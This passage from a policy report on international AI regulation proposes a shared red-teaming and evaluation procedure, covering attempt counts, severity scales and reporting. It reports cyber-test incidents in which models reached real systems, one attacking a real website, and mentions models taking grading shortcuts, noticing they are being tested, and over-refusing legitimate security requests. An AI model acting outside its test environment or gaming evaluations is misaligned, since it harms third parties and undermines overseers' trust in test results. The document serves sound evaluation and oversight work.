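Critics say the framework is a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order and to the two-week restricted launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, limited this launch to organisations vetted by the government.

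Both episodes happened before the framework was complete, so they are evidence of how the administration behaves rather than of what the framework contains. A developer that fears losing a launch may not care about the distinction. Still, informal pressure is a weak basis for a lasting system, and Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a compulsory permit that no statute authorizes.

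The secrecy is probably a bigger problem for other governments than the pressure. They can't tell which American models have gone through the tests, and they can't design their own rules to fit. De Mooy suggests borrowing from export controls on encryption, where the United States published the key lengths that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review of an AI model.

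Little had changed by early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies in a separate White House accord, also voluntary, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

US state laws are binding, but they require less than their reputation suggests. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, both require large developers to publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, roughly those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Legislators in both states considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea, while Illinois kept it in a law approved in 2026. According to CSIS, the heavier proposals have generally failed and the ones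 closest to existing industry practice have passed.

### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act puts the most capable general-purpose models in a special category, "systemic risk". A model enters it once its training uses 10²⁵ operations, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises models, can also designate a smaller one. This power helps when a model trained with less compute turns out to be dangerous. Neither the Californian law nor any law that relied on compute alone would cover such a model.

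Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect them against attack. The Act is vague about how to do this. The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show compliance in another way.

The Code goes further than the Act on outside testing, which industry objected to. According to CSIS, signatories must use third-party evaluators unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they can't find suitable experts. The Code and the American state laws both cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, but the Code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

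Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that does the evaluating has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They can't examine every covered model in depth, so the Commission will have to depend heavily on what developers and outside evaluators hand over. It began by asking for documents, making its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

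The Act's usage rules are on a separate timetable. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the changes an amending law made in July. Bans on practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work have applied since February 2025 and remain in force. The law postponed the requirements for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. The delay didn't change the four duties for the most capable models, which suggests that a government can revise many of its usage rules without affecting a shared test procedure.

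### Three conditions for permitted divergence

Members of an arrangement can leave a national rule alone if it meets three conditions:

- its effects stay mostly inside the country;
- the country can enforce it there;
- it does not force developers to build or test the model differently for each market.

The condition about effects follows from the argument over spillovers. Other countries have little reason to interfere with a rule if the people who bear its consequences can vote on it.

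Enforcement at home matters because a government that can't enforce its rule must either let people believe in a protection that doesn't exist or press the developer to change the model for everyone, which would impose the rule on other countries too.

The condition about building and testing protects the common practice. If a developer trains one version of a model for Brazil and another for Japan, a red team that has attacked the Brazilian version can't predict with confidence how the Japanese one will behave, and each country has to start again. A filter on the developer's server is much less of a problem because the model underneath stays the same. Findings about what the model can do still hold in both countries, and testers only have to repeat the work on the filter.

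Rules that differ only in strictness rarely force a developer to make separate versions of a model, since it can meet the stricter rule everywhere. Contradictory rules are harder to handle. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, who heads an American technology trade group, that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Developers can also handle additional tests more easily than competing ones. If the EU asks for a test of manipulation that California doesn't require, the developer can add it to a common set without changing anything else.

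The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work easily meets all three conditions. The people affected work in the EU, national authorities can enforce the ban against their employers, and the same underlying model can be sold elsewhere.

American politicians have proposed a similar division between federal and state law. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, while letting them keep their rules for deployers and users. That is close to the line between process rules and usage rules. At the panel Keith covered, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, proposed that states keep responsibility for deepfakes, fraud and children's safety, and that federal law deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

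*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a November revision of the bill that would instead make the federal rule a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. An international floor would let countries join without weakening their laws, but somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective. Fifty hours of testing by skilled attackers may protect people better than 200 hours with a checklist. A stricter rule that demands a different method would also still require separate testing. The bill was not law in early December, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Republican co-author had not yet signed on to the changes.

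Nobody has a good estimate of what divergence costs. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an estimate that the federal government would save about $600 billion through 2035 if it overrode state AI laws. That estimate shouldn't carry much weight, because it comes from CCIA itself and $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from an assumed faster adoption of AI. The benefits of divergence are just as hard to estimate, though Illinois will produce some evidence on whether compulsory outside evaluation works.

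### Grok and the limits of a national ban

In December 2025 Grok's users found that the chatbot would undress real people in photographs they uploaded. It was soon producing thousands of sexualised images an hour, some of children. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, the British communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, French authorities raided X's offices, and California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter. xAI then stopped Grok from making such images in the jurisdictions where they were illegal.

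This is a fairly impressive demonstration of what national usage rules can do. Governments needed no treaty or common definition. They could enforce their rules against xAI because Grok ran on the company's own servers, and xAI could obey each government by changing what users in that country could generate, without training a separate model for Indonesia. The rules therefore met the conditions about enforcement and about building the model.

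They failed on effects, because Indonesian law protected a woman in Jakarta from Grok's users in Indonesia and from nobody else.

Just Security blames missing infrastructure and proposes a network through which testing institutes would exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours. Faster warnings would have helped regulators start earlier, but they wouldn't have closed the gap for images of adults, because xAI followed each country's law and the laws differed. To close it, countries would have to agree on a minimum ban. Just Security notes that such images of children are not protected expression anywhere, so in that case governments lacked quick, joint enforcement, and better channels between them might have made a real difference.

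The EU has since written its own ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps off their services. Going through app stores and search engines is a sensible way to enforce a usage rule against small foreign developers, who may have no office or assets in the EU.

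The ban also shows how a usage rule can affect development. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a general-purpose image tool is prohibited if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of its design or training and the tool lacks adequate safeguards. Examples of safeguards in the recitals include output filters, refusal training and cleaning the training data. A provider can apply a filter only in Europe, but cleaning the training data changes the model for users everywhere.

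This isn't necessarily a reason to object. No government requires models to be able to make these images, so a developer can comply everywhere without breaking another country's law. Using the same technique on political speech would be much harder to accept. If one government made a developer remove accounts of a massacre from the training data, users in every other country would also get a model missing that history. An arrangement could reasonably allow national filters on political content but not national demands on training.

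### Openly released weights

A country can control a model only if someone within its reach can change or withdraw it, as xAI could with Grok. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can do this, because even if a government orders a website to remove the file, copies will already be on other sites and private disks.

A rule on publishing weights therefore fails the condition about effects. It also fails the condition about enforcement for every country except the developer's own. In effect, the most lenient country with a capable developer decides for the rest.

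Few countries seem ready for this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements on an indicator that combines data governance, supply-chain security and open-source ecosystems. The indicator is too broad to show how many have a policy on open weights, but the result gives no reason for optimism. The reported American exemption would cover open-source releases, the only kind that no government can reverse.

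Countries keep more legal power over the use of open models than over their release. A hospital in Seoul that runs a downloaded model is still subject to Korean law, and so is a company that builds a product on it. Countries can keep setting different rules for these visible users, but they lose control over criminals and over individuals who run the model in private.

There are good reasons not to ban publishing weights altogether. A government with no frontier developer can run an open model on its own computers, keep its citizens' data at home, and carry on if a foreign supplier cuts it off. The nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's models makes the risk of a cutoff hard to dismiss. Releasing most open models also poses little danger to other countries. A common rule is justified only for models that would give substantial help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. Members need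 at least to test these models before the weights are published and to warn each other. Each country can keep its own policy for less dangerous models.

### A licence with its own test

A country can set a licensing rule on its own without changing how red teams work. For example, a ministry may charge a fee, require a local representative, or refuse any model that completes more than 50 of 100 hacking tasks.

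The situation is different if the licence prescribes the red-teaming method. If five countries each required 200 hours of attacks by their own method before granting a permit, the developer would have to arrange 1,000 hours of testing. If the five shared one 200-hour exercise and each added 20 hours of local tests, the total would be 300 hours.

The extra hours may be a smaller problem than the changes that later tests require. Suppose the third country's testers find a serious weakness and the developer retrains the model to fix it. The first two countries have then licensed a version that the developer no longer wants to sell. They can accept the new version without testing it, which undermines the purpose of the licence, or test again and perhaps find something that requires another change. The developer might keep a separate version for each market to avoid reopening old licences. The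 licensing rule would then have become a process rule, and it would fail the condition about building and testing.

Existing rules could lead to something like this, even though none of them was written to obstruct the others. China's assessment covers political content that no other government would test in the same way. The American framework uses a classified benchmark, so a developer may be unable to show another government how its model was attacked. Illinois and the EU's Code both call for outside evaluators but may not accept the same kind of evaluation.

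A country may have good reasons to want its own test. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Swahili, and a shared exercise run by English speakers would miss this. The country can add its own test for this, provided that it also accepts the record of the shared exercise as evidence. Its ministry can still refuse the licence, but it can't make the developer repeat the shared part by a different method. A government that distrusts the other members' testers will not accept this restriction.

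### Whether strict European rules spread by themselves

Countries would hardly need an arrangement if the size of the EU's market made its rules the world's rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this process the "Brussels effect". A company that can't afford to leave the European market adapts its product to European law. If separate versions are expensive, it sells the European one everywhere. Other governments can then easily copy the law because their companies already comply with it.

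Chatham House finds that this effect "has yet to materialize" in AI. Governments that might have followed the EU have instead moved away from hard regulation, turned to other regional bodies, or pursued bilateral relations with the United States and China. Chatham House also notes the criticism that the EU regulates an industry in which it has few companies. The EU has also softened its position, for example by relying on a voluntary Code.

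CSIS doubts that European influence explains the similarities between the EU's rules and American state laws. A 2023 American executive order set an early compute threshold that most state bills still use. Many of the same researchers, campaigners and companies then worked on both the Code and the state bills. The thresholds reported for South Korea and China fit this account, since both are near the American figure of 10²⁶, which is ten times the European one.

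The Brussels effect depends on separate versions for different countries being expensive, which is not the case for most usage rules. For example, xAI could easily block images in Grok country by country, so it did not sell the strictest version everywhere.

European process rules, such as testing duties, could spread in practice even if no other parliament copied them. A developer that tests a model for the EU has also tested the model it sells in Canada, and if it fixes a weakness during training, Canadians get the improvement too. There is some evidence for this spread. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the Code, and CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found considerable overlap between the Code and companies' own published frameworks. But many companies had made similar promises at Seoul before the Code existed, and the overlap may only mean that the Code's drafters wrote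 down what companies were already doing.

Even with a strong effect of this kind, other governments, such as Kenya's or Canada's, would have no right to see the evaluations the developer gives the AI Office and no say in how the tests were run. The EU could also postpone or weaken the duties for its own reasons, as it has done with its high-risk rules. Countries that want a common procedure they can rely on will probably have to agree on one.

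## Writing a shared procedure for red-teaming and evaluation

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators. It is the closest thing governments have to a shared test procedure. The guide covers automated evaluation of language models, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers, but it does not cover red-teaming. Members of an arrangement could therefore adopt most of the guide for their capability tests but would have to write their own red-teaming procedure.

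### Where the guide came from

On 30 January 2026 the American testing body published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark tests, which give a model a fixed set of tasks and score its answers automatically. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The agency took comments until 31 March. The Network's guide refers to the draft at nearly every step.

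On 13 February the Network published eight points its members had agreed on. NIST said this consensus reflected many of the American body's efforts, including the draft. The common method is therefore largely American in origin, which probably makes it easier to keep the United States involved.

Most of the eight points would be hard to object to. In the AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, and write headline findings that non-specialists can follow. Even testers with little money should check their results, for instance by reading transcripts. The members also want evaluators to consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work less well in some of them.

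Talks with industry left five questions open: the role of risk models, the sharing of sensitive details, what a tester should do first when resources are short, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone. The AI Security Institute describes answers that individual members have since proposed. France's institute recommends starting from the decision that the test will inform and asking which results would change it. Testers would then run cheap tests to find out whether expensive ones are worthwhile. This is one institute's advice, so the others would still have to accept it before an arrangement could rely on it.

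### Stating the purpose and choosing the tests

The guide begins with the purpose of the test. An evaluator may want to compare several models or find out how much one model would help a hacker, and almost every later choice depends on that purpose.

Next, the evaluator defines exactly what the test will measure, which the Network calls the measurement construct. "Good at hacking" is too vague, because finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it are different skills, and the Network wants evaluators to measure such components separately. The evaluator then has to justify the claim that the test measures the construct. For example, a multiple-choice quiz on computer security measures knowledge, and a model could get full marks on it without being able to break into anything.

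The guide assumes that evaluators will mostly use existing tests. They should read some of the questions, check how the test grades answers, and look for a human score to compare with. Tests of frontier models are especially likely to be saturated, meaning that the best models all score too highly for the test to distinguish them, or contaminated, meaning that the questions were in a model's training data.

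Keeping the questions private reduces contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new voluntary programme in which developers submit a model and NIST tests it on data the developers haven't seen. The programme is starting with few datasets and tasks, and NIST has warned against reading too much into early results. Members of an arrangement could share a private set of questions, but a leak from any member would spoil the set for all.

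Evaluators must also decide whether to automate grading. Automation favours whatever a machine can score easily, which may not be what the evaluator cares about. If they automate, the Network advises them to compare a representative sample of the machine's grades with human judgements.

This approach has a gap that matters for dangerous abilities. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the American draft, argues that accuracy is not enough and that reliability should be a separate objective. Suppose one model completes the same 60 of 100 tasks every time, and another has a 60% chance of completing each task on each attempt. Both average 60. But given three attempts per task, the first still completes 60 and the second completes about 94. A company looking for a dependable assistant would probably prefer the first, while a government worried about persistent attackers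 has more reason to fear the second.

### The same scoring, but not always the same prompts

The protocol is the full set of instructions for a test: which tasks to include, how to put them to the model, and how to score the answers. The guide says that scoring should always use the same criteria and graders, but that prompts and settings may differ from model to model if the aim is to find each model's best performance.

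Suppose testers give models A and B the same 100 hacking tasks with the same prompt. A completes 60 and B completes 40, partly because B misunderstands the format. When the testers rewrite the prompt for B, it completes 70. The score of 40 is useful to a customer who will use the original prompt, but the score of 70 is more useful to a government, since an attacker would also rewrite the prompt until it worked. Either comparison with A is fair only if the testers use the same definition of a completed task for both models.

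This seems right, but it makes results harder to compare across countries, because a best-performance score depends on how hard the testers tried. If one institute spends three weeks fitting prompts and another spends three days, their scores for the same model may differ. The Network wants evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect, but it doesn't set a common amount of effort. Members could agree on a minimum. They could also report how the score rose during the work, which would show whether it was still rising when the testers stopped.

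Differences in test software can matter just as much. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that supposedly identical evaluations can produce scores up to 20 percentage points apart. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, traced conflicting scores for the same model to different testing software. On a 100-task test, a 20-point difference equals the gap between a country that requires extra safeguards once a model completes 50 tasks and one that requires them at 70.

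### Getting the best performance without fooling oneself

Capability elicitation works by trial and error. The evaluator changes the wording, the format or the amount of reasoning the model may do, and sees whether the score improves. These changes may end up suiting only the questions they were tested on, in which case the score overstates how well the model would do on others.

To address this, the Network recommends dividing the tasks into separate sets. Evaluators use two to five tasks for first experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. They shouldn't look at the final set until tuning is over. The Network considers breaking this rule one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

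Dividing the tasks leaves fewer for the final score, which makes the score less precise. If a test has 100 tasks, about 20 may be left for the final score. If the model completes 12 of those 20, or 60%, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40% to 80%, so testers can't tell whether the model is above a threshold of 50% or even 70%. With 100 final tasks at the same success rate, the interval would be roughly 50% to 70%. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. A shared procedure should therefore fix a minimum number of final tasks and let testers choose the proportions.

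Several settings can change a result without anyone intending it:

- A model's answers vary even when testers turn its randomness down to zero.
- Two companies may serve what is nominally the same model with materially different capabilities.
- More reasoning generally improves the score and raises the bill.

Evaluators should record all of these, and should say whether the model's safeguards were on and whether anyone tried to get past them.

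### Running, logging and debugging

The Network advises evaluators to number each version of their test code so that anyone can trace a score to the code that produced it. It prefers that they use established software such as Inspect, from the British institute, or Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. It also advises them to run the full test only after small trial runs have shown that it works.

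During the run, testers keep complete logs, including what the model received, what it answered and how the automatic grader produced its result. They need this detail because an average score can hide faults that are obvious in a transcript. They also label the logs to show which runs were practice and which count.

Debugging continues throughout, because a model may have found a shortcut to the answer without doing the task, or politely refused and had the software count the refusal as inability. It may also have noticed that it was being tested. Models sometimes write this in their reasoning, but the Network warns that a model may notice without writing it down.

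The copy under test may also have been weakened, for example because the company running it compressed the weights to save money. Evaluators can detect this by comparing their early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This check is sensible, but it relies on the developer's own figures, so an independent tester who finds a lower score should look for a fault in the set-up without assuming that the developer is right.

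### What the guide leaves out

Red-teaming is explicitly out of scope, including the parts of it that testers can automate. So are four other kinds of test that an official is likely to need:

- agent tests, in which a model uses tools and works through a long task on its own;
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to whether it can;
- human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with, say, an internet search;
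- assessments that need a professional's judgement.

The guide also doesn't explain how to build new tests or interpret results. Leaving out interpretation suits countries that want to keep their own thresholds. Leaving out agents is more serious, because a model that finds and exploits software flaws by itself is working as an agent. The guide therefore covers only part of the method for testing the danger that prompted the American order. The Network says that many of the guide's practices apply to agents too, and its members plan to work on agents next. It has said only that future publications may address red-teaming.

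Standards bodies are further along in planning a shared procedure. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have a joint series on testing AI, and ISO/IEC (2025) published part 2, a general overview. Part 7 will cover red-teaming. According to the ISO/IEC entry, its planned scope includes definitions, ways to identify risks and attack routes, and methods for planning and carrying out an exercise. Work began in April 2025, and *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, still lists it as an approved work item, which is an early stage. Part 8, on text-generating systems, is also unfinished and, according to ISO/IEC, will build on part 7.

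Industry has moved faster. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) in October. The manual sets out eight phases, from planning to remediation, and emphasises reproducible findings. Governments could borrow its vocabulary while they wait for ISO, but they would still have to settle matters particular to them, such as how much testing is enough for another country to rely on.

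### Why two honest red teams can report opposite findings

A red team is often looking for something that happens rarely, so its finding depends heavily on how many times it tries. Suppose each attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% in 10 attempts and 87% in 100. So if one institute makes 10 attempts and another makes 100, there is a 71% chance that the first finds nothing while the second finds a weakness. A minister would then see one clean report and one alarming report about the same model, even though neither institute had made a mistake.

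Agreeing on the number of attempts only partly prevents conflicting findings. If an attack succeeds on 2% of attempts, two institutes that each make 10 attempts will reach opposite findings 30% of the time, with one seeing a success and the other seeing none. An institute needs 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Institutes can avoid much of the confusion by reporting a range for the success rate. With 95% confidence, no successes in 10 attempts rules out only rates above about 26%, while no successes in 100 attempts rules out rates above about 3%. The two reports would then not seem to contradict each other, because the first institute's range includes 2%.

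They also have to say how they combined the attempts. In this example, an institute could report that 2% of attempts succeed on average, or that the model is broken in 87% of campaigns, meaning at least one of 100 attempts works. Both measures are legitimate. The first shows how much effort an attack takes, and the second shows how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed.

Patient attackers may make far more attempts than any red team. If an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, a red team that makes 100 attempts has only about a 10% chance of finding the weakness, while attackers who make 10,000 attempts can expect to succeed ten times.

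The least realistic assumption here is that attempts are independent. Suppose half of all red teams know an approach that works in 4% of attempts, and the other half know none that works. The average success rate across teams is still 2%, but a randomly chosen team that makes 100 attempts has only a 49% chance of finding the weakness, because more attempts don't help a team that has no working approach. A team may also learn from its failures and succeed more often in later attempts. A minimum number of attempts therefore can't replace a requirement for skilled and varied testers.

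### What members would have to settle for red-teaming

The table below is a proposal for dividing a red-teaming procedure into a common part and a part that each member can decide. It follows from the earlier conclusion that members should set tighter requirements for what testers report than for how they attack.

| Term | Fix in common | Leave flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A few attackers, with their skills and resources | Extra threats and local languages |
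| Access | Named categories and a minimum | Deeper access where a tester has it |
| Safeguards | Separate results with safeguards on and off | What each country wants blocked |
| Testers | What they disclose about skills and interests | Whom to hire |
| Hours and attempts | A definition of "attempt" and a minimum of each | Choice of attacks; extra time |
| Severity | Levels, with a written guide to scoring | The level at which a government acts |
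| Stopping rule | When counting ends; when to halt for safety | Further testing, reported separately |
| Report | A short compulsory core | Annexes |

#### Threat model

A threat model describes who might misuse the model, what they want, and what skills and resources they have. The Network hasn't agreed that every evaluation needs a theory of harm, but a red team can hardly work without one, because it has to know which attacker to imitate. "A criminal with ordinary programming skills and a month to spend" leads to a different exercise from "a foreign intelligence service".

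Singapore's institute, in its paper on testing whole systems, first identifies the relevant risks and then builds realistic test environments and representative data. That order would suit red-teaming too. It also helps with external validity, meaning that results hold outside the test. The EU's Code of Practice requires this of model evaluations in its appendix on testing.

Members could agree on three or four attackers and let each country add others. Kenya, for instance, might add one who writes in Swahili.

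#### Access and safeguards

Testers who can use only the public chat window may miss weaknesses that testers with access to the developer's documents and technical staff would find. The procedure must at least require testers to state what kind of access they had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from audits of limited duration to continuous verification, and members could use similar labels.

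The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR and the research organisation RAND, has also drawn up minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office has endorsed their key provisions. Starting from a document that some evaluators and a regulator already accept is probably easier than negotiating a new one.

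The Network's guide only requires evaluators to say whether safeguards were on or off, and why. A shared red-teaming procedure should require results with safeguards on and with them off, because countries may base their thresholds on either. If a model completes 60 dangerous tasks with safeguards off and 3 with them on, a report that gives only one number will alarm or reassure people too much. For a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, the result with safeguards off should count for more, since users can remove the safeguards.

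Safeguards can also block too much. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) points out that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, and it counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. The three write for Scale AI, a vendor that benefits from demand for testing, but the point is sound, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score if testers counted only harmful answers. The shared exercise should therefore include ordinary requests from legitimate users. Each country can then decide how many wrongful refusals it will accept in exchange for fewer harmful answers.

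#### Testers' expertise

*Audit Cards* (2025) lists six kinds of background information that an evaluation report should provide, including who the testers were and what resources they could use. It also found that most existing reports omit the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, or level of access. If such a report lists no problems, readers can't tell whether the model is robust or the testers weren't capable of finding its flaws.

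Requiring all testers to hold a certain certificate would be premature, since nobody knows which training makes a good red-teamer. It would also exclude people whose knowledge is local. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which brings in universities and regional experts to find risks that the company's own staff might overlook. Members could do the same by lending testers to each other. The report would list the testers' languages, relevant professional experience and payments from the developer.

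Experts may be as important for judging a model's output as for attacking the model. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents and having cyber specialists decide whether what the agent built is dangerous. A non-specialist may mistake impressive-looking but useless code for a real threat. This mistake is probably even easier to make with biological questions, and few countries have people who can check.

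#### Hours and attempts

In an hour of red-teaming, a person may hold five careful conversations with a model while a program sends thousands of automatic requests. If a procedure requires only a number of hours, a slow team can meet it with little testing. If it requires only a number of attempts, a team can meet it overnight with a program that repeats minor variations of one request.

Members also have to define an attempt, which could be a single message, a whole conversation, or a complete agent run. If one institute counts a 20-message conversation as one attempt and another counts it as 20, their success rates for the same work differ by a factor of 20. Counting whole conversations or runs seems better, because an attacker cares about the outcome, not how many messages it took.

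The minimum number of attempts should depend on how rare a weakness members want to detect. A 95% chance of finding a weakness takes 149 attempts if attacks on it succeed 2% of the time, but nearly 3,000 if they succeed 0.1% of the time. Automated attacks can feasibly reach 3,000 attempts, but expecting that many from skilled people is unrealistic. It would make sense to set a low minimum for human testers and a much higher one for programs, and to report their results separately. Small institutes could follow the French advice and begin with the cheap automated tests.

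#### Severity scale

A count of successful attacks means little if one success is a rude joke and another is working attack code. Oathout and colleagues score the user's request separately from the model's response. A single score would blur the difference between a terrible request that gets a vague, useless answer and a fairly innocent one that gets detailed help with a crime. The second case is more worrying for a government.

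They also recommend agreeing on what counts as a violation before the test starts. Otherwise, a developer can argue afterwards that an embarrassing answer was harmless, or a tester can broaden the definition to have something to report. Registering the definitions in advance would prevent both, and the Network already considers preregistration best practice for evaluations in general.

When they tested models with 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, violations made up 44% of the leading open-weight model's answers, under 16% for each of the closed frontier models, and under 1% for the best two. The gap between 44% and 1% is probably too large for the definition of "violation" alone to explain, but a stricter or looser definition could easily change the order of models with similar scores.

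The Network's guide describes how to write a scoring rubric with subject experts. The rubric has a few distinct levels, each with explicit criteria that an answer must meet. Several graders can then score the same answers, and members can check how often the graders agree. The levels should describe how much real help an answer gives, not whether it is legal. An insult to a head of state would then get no score on the common scale, and a country that bans such insults could test for them separately.

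#### Stopping rule

A shared procedure should fix the number of attempts in advance, because a team that stops at its first success will, on average, overstate the success rate. If that success comes on the twelfth attempt, the team would report a rate of about 8%, although the true rate may be 2%. A team that always completes its planned 100 attempts will sometimes estimate too high and sometimes too low, but its estimates will be right on average. If a team finds something serious early, it can warn the developer at once and still finish the count, provided the developer doesn't change the model in the meantime. Attacks on a repaired version should be counted separately.

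Safety is another reason to stop. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recounts how Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed until somebody told them. In a test that the evaluation company Irregular ran for OpenAI, a supposedly isolated environment was connected to the internet. The target's made-up name happened to match a real website, which the model attacked, mistaking it for part of the exercise.

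Three cases in 141,000 runs is a low rate, but countries that test each other's models will do many runs, and the victim may be in a third country that never agreed to the exercise. The procedure should require testers to halt as soon as a model acts outside the test environment. American agencies published ten voluntary practices for such incidents in October. They include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down the behaviour, and confirming containment before agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Members could adopt these steps with little change, but they would have to add whom to notify when the affected system is abroad.

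#### Report format

Public reporting on ordinary benchmarks is poor, so a common format would have much to improve. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the work. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

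When Reuel and colleagues compared reports by developers and third parties on the same tests, the third parties had reported 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers none. Red-teaming seems even less visible. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), an interview study of people who build safety benchmarks, found that companies use red-team findings to keep their internal tests up to date but rarely document or share how they do it.

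The public institutes agree that report templates help. What they and industry couldn't settle was how flexible a template should be. Reuel and colleagues prefer a permissive form that is useful even when half empty, because long checklists cost evaluators a lot of work and few people have adopted them. That is a good argument against a long compulsory form, but a form with nothing compulsory would probably reproduce the gaps they found. A page of compulsory entries seems a reasonable compromise:

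- the exact model version and the dates of testing;
- the threat model, the access and the state of the safeguards;
- the testers' skills and interests;
- hours, attempts and successes at each level of severity;
- the reason for stopping, and any faults in the test.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's institute and published by the country's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to give enough information for people to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. That is a sensible aim for everything beyond the compulsory page. Details that would help an attacker need to be handled separately and can be left off that page.

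Testers should also record which configuration each run used. SC Media raises the case of an evaluator that discovers three months later that it had misconfigured its test environment. Without that record, it can't tell its clients which results are affected. The problem would be worse among countries, because several governments might have acted on the same faulty result.

The EU's Code requires evaluations to be reproducible. No two people will hold the same conversation with a model, but a red team can save a successful attack and run it again, 100 times if necessary, to measure how often it works. Another institute can run the saved attack to confirm that the weakness exists and check later whether the developer has fixed it, though this won't reproduce the search that led to the weakness.

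## Checking that different countries get the same result

Two competent institutes can follow the same written procedure and still get different results, because the procedure leaves them some choices and their software may contain faults that neither has noticed. Members of an arrangement therefore need to compare their results on the same model before they rely on each other's tests.

The Network's members have run joint exercises to find out why results differ. They published the first in November 2024, the second in early 2025 and the third in July 2025. They found many causes of disagreement, but only the first report shows several institutes' scores on the same tests side by side.

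### Repeatability and reproducibility

A test is repeatable if the same tester, using the same method, gets nearly the same result each time. It is reproducible if a different tester also gets nearly the same result.

Institutes should first check that their own results are repeatable. If an institute's score moves by ten points from one day to the next, a ten-point gap between it and a foreign institute is little evidence of a real difference. But a repeatable test isn't necessarily reproducible. An institute whose software cuts off long answers may get the same low score every time, while other institutes get a higher one.

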